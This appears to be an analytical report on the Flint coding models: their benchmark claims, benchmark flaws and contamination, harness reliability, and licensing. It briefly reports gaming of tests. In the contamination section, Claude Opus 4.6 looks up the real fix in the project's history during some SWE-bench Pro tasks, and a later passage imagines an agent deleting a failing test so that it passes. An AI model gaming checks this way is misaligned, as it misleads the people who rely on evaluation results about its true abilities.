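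The overview chart in the launch post also averages all six tests, so instruction following makes up a third of the average. 杨 notes that Flint had the highest IFBench score of the models shown. A six-point lead on IFBench alone would raise the average by one point, but it would be weak evidence of skill at repairing software.

### The published scores

Recursive published Flint 1.0's scores as chart images, and 杨 gives a number only for SWE-bench Pro v2. Local Model Watch lists Flint 1.1's scores from the model card. The most useful figures for rivals come from the August 2026 announcement of Ornith-1.5, a family of open models (Ornith, 2026). It compares the family's 35-billion-parameter MoE model with several others. The table combines the scores from these sources, with a dash where the source gives no score.

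| Model | Design | SWE-bench Pro v2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | Harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint 1.0 | MoE | 89.7% | – | – | mini-swe-agent | Recursive, via 杨 |
| Flint 1.1 | MoE | 91.5% | 64.5% | 76.6% | mini-swe-agent; Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench | Recursive, via Local Model Watch |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | MoE | – | 68.5% | 79.0% | not given with the scores | Ornith |
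| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | MoE | – | below 68.5% | below 79.0% | not given with the scores | Ornith |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | dense | – | 51.7% | 76.0% | not given with the scores | Ornith |
| Gemma 4 31B | dense | – | 43.4% | 52.0% | not given with the scores | Ornith |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | dense | – (61.7% on the original Pro) | – | – | developer's own | Morph |

The entries for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B are upper limits, because Ornith says its model beats Qwen's on every coding and agentic benchmark. Two other rivals, Laguna XS.2 and the dense Qwen 3.6 27B, appear only in an outside test described below.

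Flint 1.1 gained 1.8 points over 1.0 on SWE-bench Pro v2, which is about 12 of the 642 tasks. With five attempts at each task, chance variation between runs gives the difference a standard error of at most 0.7 points, so the improvement is probably real. Flint 1.1 fails about a sixth fewer tasks than 1.0.

The model card for Flint 1.1 adds two tests of more general agent work, which are weak measures of coding ability. The model scored 66.8% on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many outside tools, after Recursive removed 93 broken tasks from the set of 500. It scored 66.6% on WideSearch, in which the model collects facts from the web and fills in a table.

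### Whether Flint leads the small MoE models

Recursive claims to lead its class on SWE-bench Pro v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, but on the published figures the claim is wrong for the last two. Ornith-1.5-35B, an MoE model well below the class's limit of 50 billion parameters, scored 4.0 points higher than Flint 1.1 on Terminal-Bench and 2.4 points higher on Verified. Its scores were public two months before Recursive made the claim. Flint 1.0 was probably further behind, since Recursive describes 1.1 as the better agentic coder.

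Recursive may have left Ornith out. 杨 names Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Laguna, Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4 as examples of the models on the chart, and a note under the launch post's overview chart mentions Muse. One possible reason is that Ornith's developers don't train from scratch. Willison quotes them describing the first version, Ornith-1.0, as built on the pretrained Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. But Recursive's claim covers all MoE models of this size, and a user choosing what to download has no reason to care who did the pretraining.

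Chance could explain part of the gap. If Terminal-Bench 2.1 has about as many tasks as 2.0, a four-point difference amounts to fewer than four tasks. If both developers had averaged five attempts per task, the standard error of the difference from run-to-run variation would be up to 3.2 points. On Verified, which has many more tasks, it would be at most 1.2 points, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 2.4-point gap. Chance would be more plausible if Ornith had made only one attempt per task.

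Differences in setup could explain all of it. The announcement gives Ornith's scores without naming a harness, a time limit or a rule on looked-up solutions. Ornith also trains its models to write their own scaffolds (the instructions, tools and plan for each task). If the tested model used its own scaffolds, it had help that Flint doesn't get from mini-swe-agent or Terminus 2.

The harness can matter this much. Morph reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on the original SWE-bench Pro in OpenAI's own harness and 41.0% in Scale's. Some of that difference may come from turn limits, which were 50 for some entries on Scale's leaderboard and 250 for the rest. Morph also relays a test by the imec aistack team that changed only the harness. Qwen 3.8 27B solved 33 of 64 tasks from the original Pro in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in Pi. The range is eight percentage points, but with so few tasks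 it could easily be chance.

Recursive's claim is still unsupported, because the published scores don't show which of the two models is better. Both have open weights, so Recursive could find out by running Ornith-1.5-35B in mini-swe-agent and Terminus 2 with the settings it used for Flint. Flint may well lead on SWE-bench Pro v2, because Scale released that test after Ornith published its scores.

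The claim about dense models is more modest and better supported. Flint 1.1 is 13 points above Muse Glimmer on Terminal-Bench and level with it on Verified, and more than 20 points above Gemma 4 on both. The Muse and Gemma scores come from Ornith, a competitor with little reason to find the best settings for them. Flint's lead over Gemma is still large, and Flint also runs several times faster than these models. Qwen 3.8 27B looks like the more serious rival, though its only score here is on the original SWE-bench Pro.

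Flint 1.1 also compares well with some much larger open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* lists scores of 63.8 for Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and 56.4 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion. Flint scores sixteen points below Ripple-65B, the best American open model on that list, which scores 80.5.

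### Why Flint scores higher on Pro v2 than on Verified

SWE-bench Pro is supposed to be harder than SWE-bench Verified. Morph lists eight models with scores on both Verified and the original Pro, and all eight score 15 to 26 points lower on Pro. Flint 1.1, however, scores 15 points higher on Pro v2 than on Verified.

Broken tasks probably account for much of this reversal. They lower the scores of good models because a correct solution to a broken task can still fail. Scale has removed or repaired many of the broken tasks in Pro v2, but Verified still has some.

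Qwen 3.8 27B's score gives an estimate of how much broken tasks lower results on the original Pro. Its 61.7% amounts to 451 of the 731 public tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken and Qwen failed all of those, it solved 451 of the 512 sound ones, or 88%. That is within two points of Flint 1.0's score on Pro v2, so Flint's 28-point lead could shrink to almost nothing if both models were tested on the same sound tasks.

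The estimate depends heavily on the number of broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. At those rates, Qwen would have solved 73 to 81% of the sound tasks. Some tasks counted as broken must still be passable, since Opus 5.5 scored 89.9%. A model can sometimes guess or remember the function name that an unfair test expects.

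Scale probably repaired the tests or descriptions of many tasks it kept, in addition to deleting 89 bad ones. If the 642 remaining tasks were unchanged, Flint 1.1 would have scored 80.4% on the original set even if it had failed all 89 deleted tasks. That would put it slightly above the 80.0% that Morph lists for Claude Fable 5, which is hard to believe of a model with 2.5 billion active parameters.

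The same arithmetic works for Verified. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reports that it audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found 82 of them (59.4%) flawed. Without those 82, Verified has 418 tasks. Flint 1.1 solves 383 tasks on average, so if it fails every flawed one, it solves 91.6% of the rest, almost exactly its score on Pro v2. The close match is partly luck, because Flint surely passes a few of the flawed tasks and the audit covered only part of the set, but it shows that the two scores are compatible.

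Scores far above this level on Verified need another explanation. Claude Fable 5's 95.0% means it solved 475 tasks, at least 57 of which must be among the 82 flawed ones. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce details of the original fixes from memory, which would help with the flawed tasks. A 40-billion-parameter model has less room to memorise, so Flint's lower score on Verified may be a more accurate measure of coding ability.

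Pro's task descriptions are also unusually detailed. Scale's annotators added a list of requirements and the names of the functions and classes that the tests would call. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows one Pro task with 6,008 characters of instructions and about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI is promoting a competing benchmark with shorter instructions, so it may have picked an extreme case. But a 107-line change with a description that spells out what to build can be easier than a four-line change with only a user's vague complaint to go on. Judging by its IFBench and IFEval results, Flint is well suited to following long specifications.

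The score is therefore good evidence that Flint can make a substantial change when given precise written requirements, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what is needed from a one-line chat message.

Comparing scores on Pro v2 with older scores on the original Pro is misleading and makes Flint look implausibly strong. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 52.8% on the original SWE-bench Pro for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Flint 1.0's score on Pro v2 is 37 points higher, but the gap isn't meaningful because the scores come from different versions of the benchmark. MAI-Thinking-1 is a capable programmer, as its 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 shows.

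### Contamination and target benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model learned from its tasks or solutions during training. All the fixes in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of Pro are on GitHub, where anyone collecting training code will find them. Scale tried to discourage training on Pro's public tasks by choosing projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which *SWE-Bench Pro* presents as a legal restriction on commercial training. The licences may deter developers from using the code, but they can't prevent it. The public tasks had been online for about nine months by Flint 1.1's knowledge cutoff, and Recursive's launch post doesn't describe any attempt to remove them from the training data.

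Scale's private tasks, which come from 18 start-ups' codebases that were never public, give some idea of how much it helps a model to have seen a project before. Morph lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on the public tasks and 23.4% on the private ones, while Muse Spark 1.1 fell only from 61.5% to 51.5%. The difference suggests that some models benefit much more than others from having seen the public projects, since harder tasks alone would probably lower the scores by more similar amounts. However, with only 276 private tasks, the scores are uncertain by up to six points. A score for Flint on the private tasks would be more informative than a more precise score on Pro v2.

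A model can also find the answer during the test. The containers for the original Pro included each project's full version history, which contained the real fix. According to a March 2026 report on mini-swe-agent's project page, Claude Opus 4.6 used a search command to find the fix and then read it in 21 of 100 tasks. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the history is on the same machine. mini-swe-agent's maintainers closed the report within a week, but neither Morph's summary of the Pro v2 rules nor Recursive's notes mention the history. Anyone who reruns Flint on Pro v2 could check for this by searching the logs for commands that look through old or future versions of the project.

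Recursive says openly that Flint reached state-of-the-art results on its "target benchmarks". Training towards a type of test is normal and isn't cheating. A developer can take thousands of other projects, turn their past bug fixes into practice tasks in the same form, and reward the model when the tests pass. The model then gets better at real repairs, but it improves most on those that resemble the practice tasks, with a written description, a working test suite and a clear point at which the task is done. Ornith is trained similarly. Its system generates practice tasks and gives priority to those the model currently solves about 20% of the time, so its scores deserve the same caution.

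Flint's scores could also be inflated because an automated system, the Eureka Machine, compared many training recipes. Suppose it tried 20 equally good recipes and measured each on a benchmark with a random error of one point. The best-scoring recipe would on average appear almost 1.9 points better than it was. Repeating the test with fresh attempts removes this inflation, and Recursive's five attempts may have done so. But fresh attempts don't help if the winning recipe happens to suit the particular 642 tasks. Correcting for that requires new tasks that played no part in the choice. Recursive hasn't said whether the system used these six benchmarks to choose between recipes or kept them for the end.

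The scores are consistent with some tuning towards SWE-bench Pro. Flint's best agentic result is on that test, for which Ornith has published no score, and its results on the two tests where both models have scores are good but not the best. SWE-bench Pro's cleaner tasks and detailed descriptions explain this pattern equally well, so it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of contamination.

Other people's benchmarks have similar faults. In *Harbor Index*, the Terminal-Bench team describes reviewing the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejecting about a third as broken. One example is a SWE-bench Pro task whose tests required exact log messages that the instructions never specified. Scores on the same benchmark can also cover different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines, and it notes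 that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. If a developer left out 16 tasks that its model would have failed, a score of 76.6% would rise to 79.1%, an increase about as large as the gap between Flint and Ornith.

### An outside test

One of the few Flint scores that don't come from Recursive is from SvelteBench, which tests whether a model can write small working components in Svelte, a framework for building web pages. The benchmark's maintainer ran an NVFP4 version of Flint in Ollama. The listing doesn't show whether this was Flint 1.0 or 1.1.

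| Model | How it ran | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | online service | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | local, 4-bit | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | local, 4-bit | 93.3% |
| Flint (version not given) | local, 4-bit | 92.2% |

Laguna XS.2, one of the small models that Recursive says Flint beats, scores higher than Flint on this test, but the lead means very little. Most scores on the site move in steps of 1.1 points, which would fit 90 attempts per model, so Flint is probably one success behind Qwen and Gemma and three behind Laguna. The test also can't rank strong models, since Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.3%, below Laguna and level with a compressed Gemma, while 31 other models score 100%.

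The test does show that the compressed Flint works outside Recursive's own software and writes short pieces of web code about as well as the dense models. Flint also took about a minute per answer, compared with more than nine for Qwen, which ran at a third of the speed and wrote three times as many tokens. The tasks don't involve navigating a large project, so the result can't be used to check the agentic scores.

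### Flint and the frontier models

The best closed models are well ahead of Flint on harder work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Ornith lists Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, at 85.0%, about 20 points above Flint 1.1. Top scores are lower on newer tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) gave seven frontier models 100 expert-written tasks in unfamiliar codebases, and Opus 5.5 led with 67.3%. Opus 5.5 also leads Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, but scores only 45.5%. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), models had to build whole web products through a series of requests, and no open-weight model delivered one that fully worked. Recursive's advice to split complex tasks into smaller ones with explicit instructions fits these results, since it makes a user's work more like a SWE-bench Pro task.

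## How Flint behaves in different coding agents and in users' hands

Recursive has acknowledged that Flint 1.0 reasoned for too long and made too many tool-call errors in some harnesses. The launch benchmarks were unlikely to reveal these problems, because Recursive ran the agentic ones in very simple harnesses. Claude Code and Cline have more tools, so the model has more chances to get a call wrong.

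### How a wrong name stops a good edit

Suppose an invoicing program leaves out the tax, and the model has found the faulty line. The harness has a tool for editing files, and the model tries to use it:

```
Tool in the harness:  edit_file(path, old_text, new_text)
Call from the model:  edit_file(path="invoice.py", search="total = net",
                                replace="total = net + tax")
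```

The correction is right, but the call omits `old_text` and `new_text`, which the tool requires, so the harness returns an error and the file doesn't change. A model can follow habits from training instead of the tool definition in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, calls tools it learned in training even when the prompt doesn't define any.

A failed call with 600 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens for the call itself wastes only about five seconds at Flint's short-context speed on an M4 Pro. The call and its error message also stay in the session and take up context. Repeated failures are a bigger risk. If the model can't use the error message to correct the call, it may try the same call again. Each failure adds another bad example to the context, and the session may run out of time or context before the model has changed any code.

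Overlong reasoning also slows later rounds if it stays in the conversation history. Recursive recommends keeping it there for Flint 1.1, according to Local Model Watch. In a 30-round session on an M4 Pro, with Flint running at 68% of the bandwidth limit as it did in Recursive's speed test, 1,000 tokens of reasoning per round would take about five minutes in total to write. With 5,000 tokens per round, the total would be about 48 minutes, almost ten times as long for five times the text, because the growing KV cache slows every later token. The reasoning alone would also fill 150,000 of the 262,144 tokens available.

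### The test of Flint 1.1 in six configurations

Recursive tested Flint 1.1 to show that it had improved, using Pi, Claude Code, Cline, Codex and two versions of mini-swe-agent, one with the usual argument names and one with renamed arguments. It ran 200 tasks in each configuration, with one attempt per task. Local Model Watch reports solve rates between 91.0% and 93.5%, or 182 to 187 tasks. At most 0.4% of calls were ones the harness couldn't execute.

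Flint 1.1's average solve rate was 92.0%, compared with 81.6% for Flint 1.0, a difference of about 125 tasks out of 1,200. The gap is more than seven times its standard error, so it is too large to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Pro v2, which Recursive runs in mini-swe-agent, the gain from 1.0 to 1.1 was only 1.8 points. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that Recursive improved how Flint works with other harnesses more than it improved the model's underlying coding ability.

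The average for Flint 1.0 could hide large differences between harnesses. For example, solving 90% of the tasks in four configurations and 65% in the other two would give an average of 81.7%, almost exactly the reported figure. Recursive's admission that the trouble occurred in "some" harnesses fits uneven scores better than even ones. If the scores were uneven, people who used Flint 1.0 in a harness that suited it may notice little change, while others should notice a great deal.

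The error rate of 0.4% must be a share of calls, because a single affected task out of 200 would already be 0.5%. In a session with 50 calls, a rate of 0.4% gives an 18% chance of at least one failed call. At 0.1%, the average across the six configurations, the chance is 5%. At either rate, a model that can correct itself should seldom fail a task because of these errors. At an error rate of 5%, more than 90% of such sessions would include a failed call.

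Calls that can't be executed are no longer the main reason Flint fails. It failed about 96 of the 1,200 attempts. If each attempt took 20 calls, an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 24 bad calls. Even if each bad call made a different attempt fail, three-quarters of the failures would have had another cause.

### How far the result generalises

The configuration with renamed arguments is the most informative of the six because Flint can't succeed there by repeating the names it learned from mini-swe-agent and has to follow the definition in the prompt. All six solve rates are within 2.5 points of each other, so renaming the arguments lowered Flint's solve rate by at most 2.5 points, and perhaps not at all.

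The renaming test is still mild, because mini-swe-agent has very few arguments to rename and the rest of the harness presumably stayed the same. A company's in-house agent might have 30 tools, some with nested arguments, and an unusual format for edits. The other four harnesses are public and popular, so Recursive could easily have used them in post-training. If it did, their results show that Flint has learned those harnesses, which is useful to people who use them but is little evidence of how Flint would do in a new one. Recursive may also have trained Flint on randomly renamed arguments, which would be a sensible way to teach it to read definitions. Testing Flint in a harness that wasn't used in training would measure generalisation better.

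The high solve rates also limit the test. Flint 1.1 scores much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, so the 200 tasks were probably fairly easy for it. On easy tasks, a model has time to recover from early mistakes. A harness that makes Flint slightly worse at every step might have no visible effect on a three-step fix but cause a fifty-step one to fail.

The 0.4% figure also depends on how Recursive defines an unexecutable call. If Flint uses the right argument names but the text it tries to replace has one space fewer than the text in the file, the call is valid but the edit fails. Local Model Watch doesn't say whether the figure includes such failures. They are common with edit tools that require an exact match, so the number of calls that achieve nothing could be much higher than the number the harness rejects.

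An edit can also succeed and be a bad idea. An agent asked to make a failing test pass could delete the test using only valid calls. It could also read the same file six times, or fix the symptom in one function and leave the cause in another. The solve rate reflects mistakes that make the final result wrong, as long as the tests check for them, but not wasted time or needless changes elsewhere in the project. As a small example of the difference between valid calls and good work, the compressed 4-bit model made slightly fewer call errors than the 16-bit one (0.0% against 0.1%) but solved slightly fewer tasks.

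The other half of the original complaint was overlong reasoning, and the published results don't show how much Recursive has reduced it. They don't include how many tokens Flint 1.1 writes per task or how long it takes. The model card still lists long reasoning as a limitation, so some of the problem remains.

### How much the choice of harness matters for other models

Flint's range of 2.5 points across harnesses looks small next to results for other models. *Pi agent is just better*, by deepakness, relays a test by Composio, which connects AI agents to other software. Composio ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in eight harnesses on 30 tasks. The model passed 20 tasks in Pi, 17 in Oh My Pi, 16 each in Claude Code, Codex and Deep Agents, and 14 or 15 in the rest. In the imec aistack team's test of Qwen 3.8 27B, scores varied by eight points across three harnesses.

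Small tests produce large gaps by luck, however. The last column of this table estimates the gap between the best and worst harness that chance alone would produce on average if the harness made no difference at all:

| Model | Harness configurations | Tasks in each | Solve rates | Gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint 1.1 | 6 | 200 | 91.0–93.5% | 2.5 points | about 5 points |
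| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3 | 64 | 44–52% | 8 points | about 11 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 | 30 | 47–67% | 20 points | about 26 points |

The estimates are somewhat too high because they treat every attempt as independent, while testers normally give each harness the same tasks. Even so, none of the three tests is good evidence that one harness is better than another. Pi came first with DeepSeek's model and last with Qwen's, as you would expect if luck decided much of the order. Flint's test is the most useful because it is the largest. It would very probably have shown a drop of ten points or more in Flint's solve rate if one harness had caused it.

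There is better evidence that the harness matters for models trained with a particular one in mind. CAIS found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored higher on SWE-bench Pro in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in the bare command line of Terminus 2. The gap ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. Recursive has released an inference engine for Flint, but Flint's users depend on harnesses developed by other companies and volunteers. An update to one of these could bring back errors that Recursive has fixed. The ability to follow unfamiliar definitions is therefore more valuable for Flint than for a model with its own harness.

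The agents also differed in cost, and luck is less likely to explain that difference. In Composio's test, each successful task cost $0.028 in Pi and $0.195 in Claude Code. Pi's higher pass rate accounts for only a small part of this gap, since each attempt, successful or not, cost between five and six times as much in Claude Code. The cost of using a hosted model depends mainly on how many tokens it reads and writes, so Claude Code probably put far more text through the model.

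Flint's users don't pay for tokens, but on a laptop extra tokens take time. deepakness reports that Claude Code, despite its higher cost, was slightly faster per task than Pi, whose median was 132 seconds. A laptop processes long prompts far more slowly than a data centre does, so Pi could easily be faster there. A harness with short instructions and few tools may therefore be the better choice for someone who runs Flint locally, even if the solve rates are the same.

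### Limits and settings on the model card

Recursive intends Flint 1.1 for exploring codebases, fixing bugs, adding features and writing tests. It lists the model's limits on the model card, which Local Model Watch summarises. Most are familiar from other coding models, but some have particular consequences on a laptop.

Flint's code may be wrong, so the user has to test and review it, which takes longer than the speed figures suggest. Flint can write a 300-line change in well under a minute, but a careful reader may need 15 minutes to check it. Flint's own tests help only partly, because if it has misunderstood the request, its tests may check for the wrong behavior.

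Flint can reason for so long that it uses up the output budget, the maximum number of tokens the software allows for one reply, and stops before it reaches an answer. In a harness, the reply may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and no tool call, so the code doesn't change. The recommended budget of 32,768 tokens makes this less likely, but a reply that fails at that length wastes more than five minutes on an M4 Pro. If Flint stops for no apparent reason, the budget is worth checking first, since a program may set a much lower limit by default.

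Flint also handles only text. A web developer can't give it a screenshot of two overlapping buttons, and has to describe the problem or point to the relevant styles. Flint can't look at the page afterwards to check its fix, either. This hardly matters for a command-line program or a database query, because the results are text.

Recursive leaves users to restrict what the agent may do and where it may run commands. Running the model locally keeps code away from a remote model provider, but it doesn't protect the files on the laptop. A harness with full access can delete a folder or publish unfinished code, and if it has internet access it can send data elsewhere. A cautious user would run Flint in a container that holds only a copy of the project, without passwords or access keys, and would require approval for anything that reaches the network. These precautions apply to any coding agent,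 but they matter more for Flint because it may need more guidance than larger competing models.

Two of the recommended settings directly affect tool calls. The first is to keep the chat template that comes with the weights. It turns messages and tool definitions into the exact text format used in training, and a different template can make a good model produce calls that the harness can't read. The second is to have the harness return Flint's earlier reasoning to it at each round. Without it, Flint's context shows that it changed a file but no longer includes its explanation of why, and it may repeat or undo work.

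Many reports of bad behaviour could be due more to the setup than to the weights. Running the GGUF files requires a build of llama.cpp that supports Flint. Recursive cautions that results vary with the precision of the weights and the software, and advises users to test the combination they will use.

### Outside trials of Flint

There is very little independent evidence of how Flint behaves as a coding agent. Flint 1.1 has been out for only a few days, which is too short for anyone to have used it at length on a real project. Flint 1.0 had six weeks, and the clearest evidence from that period is users' complaints about tool calls, which Recursive's own admission supports. The complaints show that the problem was real, but working out how often it occurred would also require a count of the sessions that went well.

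The SvelteBench run is the best outside measurement so far, but its short tasks don't test tool use, which Recursive set out to improve in version 1.1. There is therefore no independent equivalent of Recursive's six-configuration test.

A user's report needs to give the version of Flint, the laptop and its memory, the file format, the engine, the harness and the output budget to be useful. If Flint keeps looping, for example, the cause could be a weakness of the model, a badly compressed file, the wrong chat template or a context limit that cut off the original instructions, and each needs a different fix.

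### Indirect evidence from similar models

Developers have used other small MoE models for longer than they have used Flint, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect from Flint, though it isn't evidence about Flint itself.

*Running local models is good now* (Boykis, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Boykis, a software developer, ran Gemma 4 26B-A4B in LM Studio on a 2022 M2 Mac with 64 GB of memory. The model uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token. It split a Python script that had started as a notebook into a project of five or six modules, then corrected the type hints. It also wrote unit tests and built a first version of a recommendation system from an empty folder. Boykis called the recommendation system "pretty basic", but it was more than she had thought possible.

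She puts the model's agentic coding at about 75% of the "accuracy/speed" of frontier models. This is a personal impression that combines two different things, and she says her sense of when a model is good enough has no scientific basis. Her informal test is whether she still has to check a local model's answers against a hosted one. The test is sensible because the user has to find the failed tasks as well as deal with them. If a frontier model completes eight tasks out of ten and a local model completes six, the local model's user has to find out which four went wrong, and may have to read all ten to do so.

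Judging by benchmark scores, Flint should manage the same kinds of jobs. Flint 1.1 scores far higher on SWE-bench Verified than Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with far more active parameters from the same family as the one Boykis used. But Flint would probably not reach its advertised speed on a Mac like Boykis's, because Recursive optimised its engine for newer chips.

Willison tried a model closer to Flint in size, the 35-billion-parameter Ornith-1.0, on a setup like the one many Flint users will have. He ran a 20 GB Q4_K_M file in LM Studio and connected it to Pi. His initial impressions were "very good", and he found that the model handled the harness proficiently over many tool calls. This kind of compression therefore doesn't have to ruin tool use in a model of this size. But first impressions usually come from short sessions on tasks the tester chose, and they tend to miss faults that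 appear after an hour of work.

Both accounts are from people who know local models well. Boykis had already used at least four model families in five programs. An experienced user notices when an agent has gone off course, stops it early and gives it a narrower task, often without thinking of this as help. Recursive advises Flint's users to work in much the same way. For example, a user who wants CSV export on an invoices page could first ask for a function that turns a list of invoices into CSV, name the file it belongs in, and specify how to write dates and empty fields. Once the function passes its tests, the user can ask for the button in a new session. Someone who asks for the whole feature in one sentence will probably have a worse experience than either account suggests.

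A developer can get more relevant evidence in an evening by taking 20 bugs from a project's past, restoring the code from before each fix, and asking Flint to repair them in the intended harness. Deleting the later history from the copy keeps Flint from looking up the fix there. If Flint repairs 14 of the 20, its true success rate on such bugs could still be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. That range is too wide for choosing between two similar models, but the developer can use the logs to see how often calls failed, how long Flint reasoned and whether they would have accepted its repairs.

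## What the Apache 2.0 licence allows and what was not released

Recursive released Flint 1.0 and 1.1 under the Apache License 2.0, a very permissive software licence from 2004. The licence covers only what Recursive published, which excludes most of what went into making Flint.

### The licence terms as they apply to weights

Under the standard text, reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, Recursive gives every user the right to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the work. The grant is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable. The licence contains no list of forbidden uses and no limit on a user's size or revenue.

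The conditions apply only to people who pass the model on. They have to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark any files they changed. If the original comes with a NOTICE file, they have to pass on its attributions too. Weight files have no comment line at the top as a program does, but a note in the file's metadata and another in the model card should be enough to mark changes.

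Recursive also licenses its patents, but only those that its contribution to Flint necessarily infringes. If Recursive held a patent on its megakernel, for example, the licence for Flint's weights would not protect someone who wrote a similar kernel for another model. A user who sues anyone, not just Recursive, claiming that Flint infringes a patent loses the patent licence on the day they sue but keeps the copyright licence.

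Recursive gives no warranty for Flint, not even that it owns everything in the model or that the model doesn't infringe anyone's rights. This matters because a coding model may reproduce training code released under stricter licences. Unless the law requires otherwise, Recursive isn't liable for damage such as lost work or a failed computer. The licence permits use of Recursive's names and trademarks only to describe where the model came from.

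It is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since an automated process produces them. *Licence Profile*, a law-journal commentary, points out that the licence's copyright grant parallels the rights listed in the US Copyright Act. Nobody wrote that list with neural networks in mind. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, expects the law to become clearer over time. The question matters little in practice for Flint, because if copyright doesn't apply, users don't need Recursive's permission to copy the weights, and Recursive mainly loses the ability to insist on notices.

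### A company that fine-tunes Flint and sells the result

A ten-person firm could train Flint 1.1 further on 50,000 repairs to accounting software and sell the result for €2,000 a year without asking permission or paying Recursive. It could keep its training examples secret and put its own terms on the modified model, including a ban on copying it. Customers who dislike those terms could still download the original Flint.

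If the firm installs the model on customers' laptops, it has to supply the Apache licence, the notices and a statement of what it changed. It doesn't have to supply these if it runs the model on its own server and sells access, because customers don't receive a copy. In both cases it may advertise the product as "based on Recursive's Flint", but it would need permission to call it "Flint Pro".

The firm takes on the legal risk. If the model deletes a customer's invoices, the customer will complain to the firm, and the firm can't recover the loss from Recursive. The firm may sell a warranty, but only on its own responsibility, and it must cover any claims against Recursive that result from it.

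The patent clause would probably never affect a firm like this. The firm would lose Recursive's patent licence if it claimed that Flint itself infringed its patent on an invoicing method, but suing a competitor for copying that method would normally not affect its rights to Flint.

### Licences of the rival models

Apache 2.0 doesn't set Flint apart from its closest rivals. Qwen 3.8 27B has the same licence, according to the card for a modified version hosted by FriendliAI. Gemma 4 probably does too, since Featherless AI's *gemma-4-E2B-it-flint* (2026) lists Apache 2.0 for one user's fine-tune of a small Gemma 4 model. That fine-tune is unrelated to Recursive, despite its name. The evidence is indirect because people who fine-tune a model don't always label its licence correctly.

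Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, has extra terms that ban a list of uses, require products to display "Built with Llama", and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Such terms carry over to models built on the licensed one. NVIDIA's *Safety & Security*, a document for an older Nemotron model built on Llama, refers users to both NVIDIA's licence and Meta's.

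Few companies will ever have 700 million users, but every company has to check its product against a licence's list of banned uses. A model with open weights can still come with such terms. A company choosing between Flint and Ornith-1.5-35B, Laguna XS.2 or Muse Glimmer should read each licence before comparing benchmark scores.

### What Recursive released and what it kept

Recursive's launch post links to the weights, the rec inference engine and setup instructions. Neither the post nor Local Model Watch's summary of the Flint 1.1 model card mentions a release of training data, training code or a technical report, so Recursive appears not to have released them. The last column shows whether the OSI's definition of open-source AI requires each item.

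| Item | Public? | Required by the OSI? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Flint 1.0 and 1.1 | Yes, under Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Compressed versions | Yes, from Recursive and from ggml-org | No |
| Code to run the model | Yes, in rec and in llama.cpp | Yes |
| Description of the training data | No sign of one | Yes |
| Training code and settings | No sign of them | Yes |
| Technical report | No sign of one | Not as such |
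| Eureka Machine | Described in posts, but no sign of a release | Arguably in part |

The launch post specifies a licence only for the weights, so a company that wants to build rec into a product should check the licence in rec's own repository.

The Eureka Machine is a borderline case. The OSI's examples of required code include code for data processing, training and "hyperparameters search" (the search for good training settings). Recursive says the Eureka Machine contributed to Flint's data, optimizers and training recipes, so at least part of the system seems to count as required code. Recursive would then have to publish some of its most valuable software to meet the definition, which it is unlikely to do.

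### Whether Flint is open source

The OSI's definition, now at version 1.0, requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Under the definition, people can exercise these freedoms only if they have the "preferred form" for making changes. For AI, that means the parameters, the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to publish data it can't legally share, but it must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected and filtered.

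Flint doesn't meet this definition. It also doesn't qualify as "open source weights", because the OSI requires the same data information and code for that term. Slides by OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open source in organisations, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the models that don't comply, although Mixtral and Granite also use Apache 2.0. The slides list OLMo and Pythia, whose developers published their data and training code, as compliant examples.

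The European Open Source AI Index has assessed Reka Flash 3.1, whose release was much like Flint's. The index found final weights and an Apache licence, but no data sources, training code or paper, and recorded the model as a "release-by-blogpost". Flint would probably do somewhat better on documentation, because its model card describes the architecture in fairly good detail.

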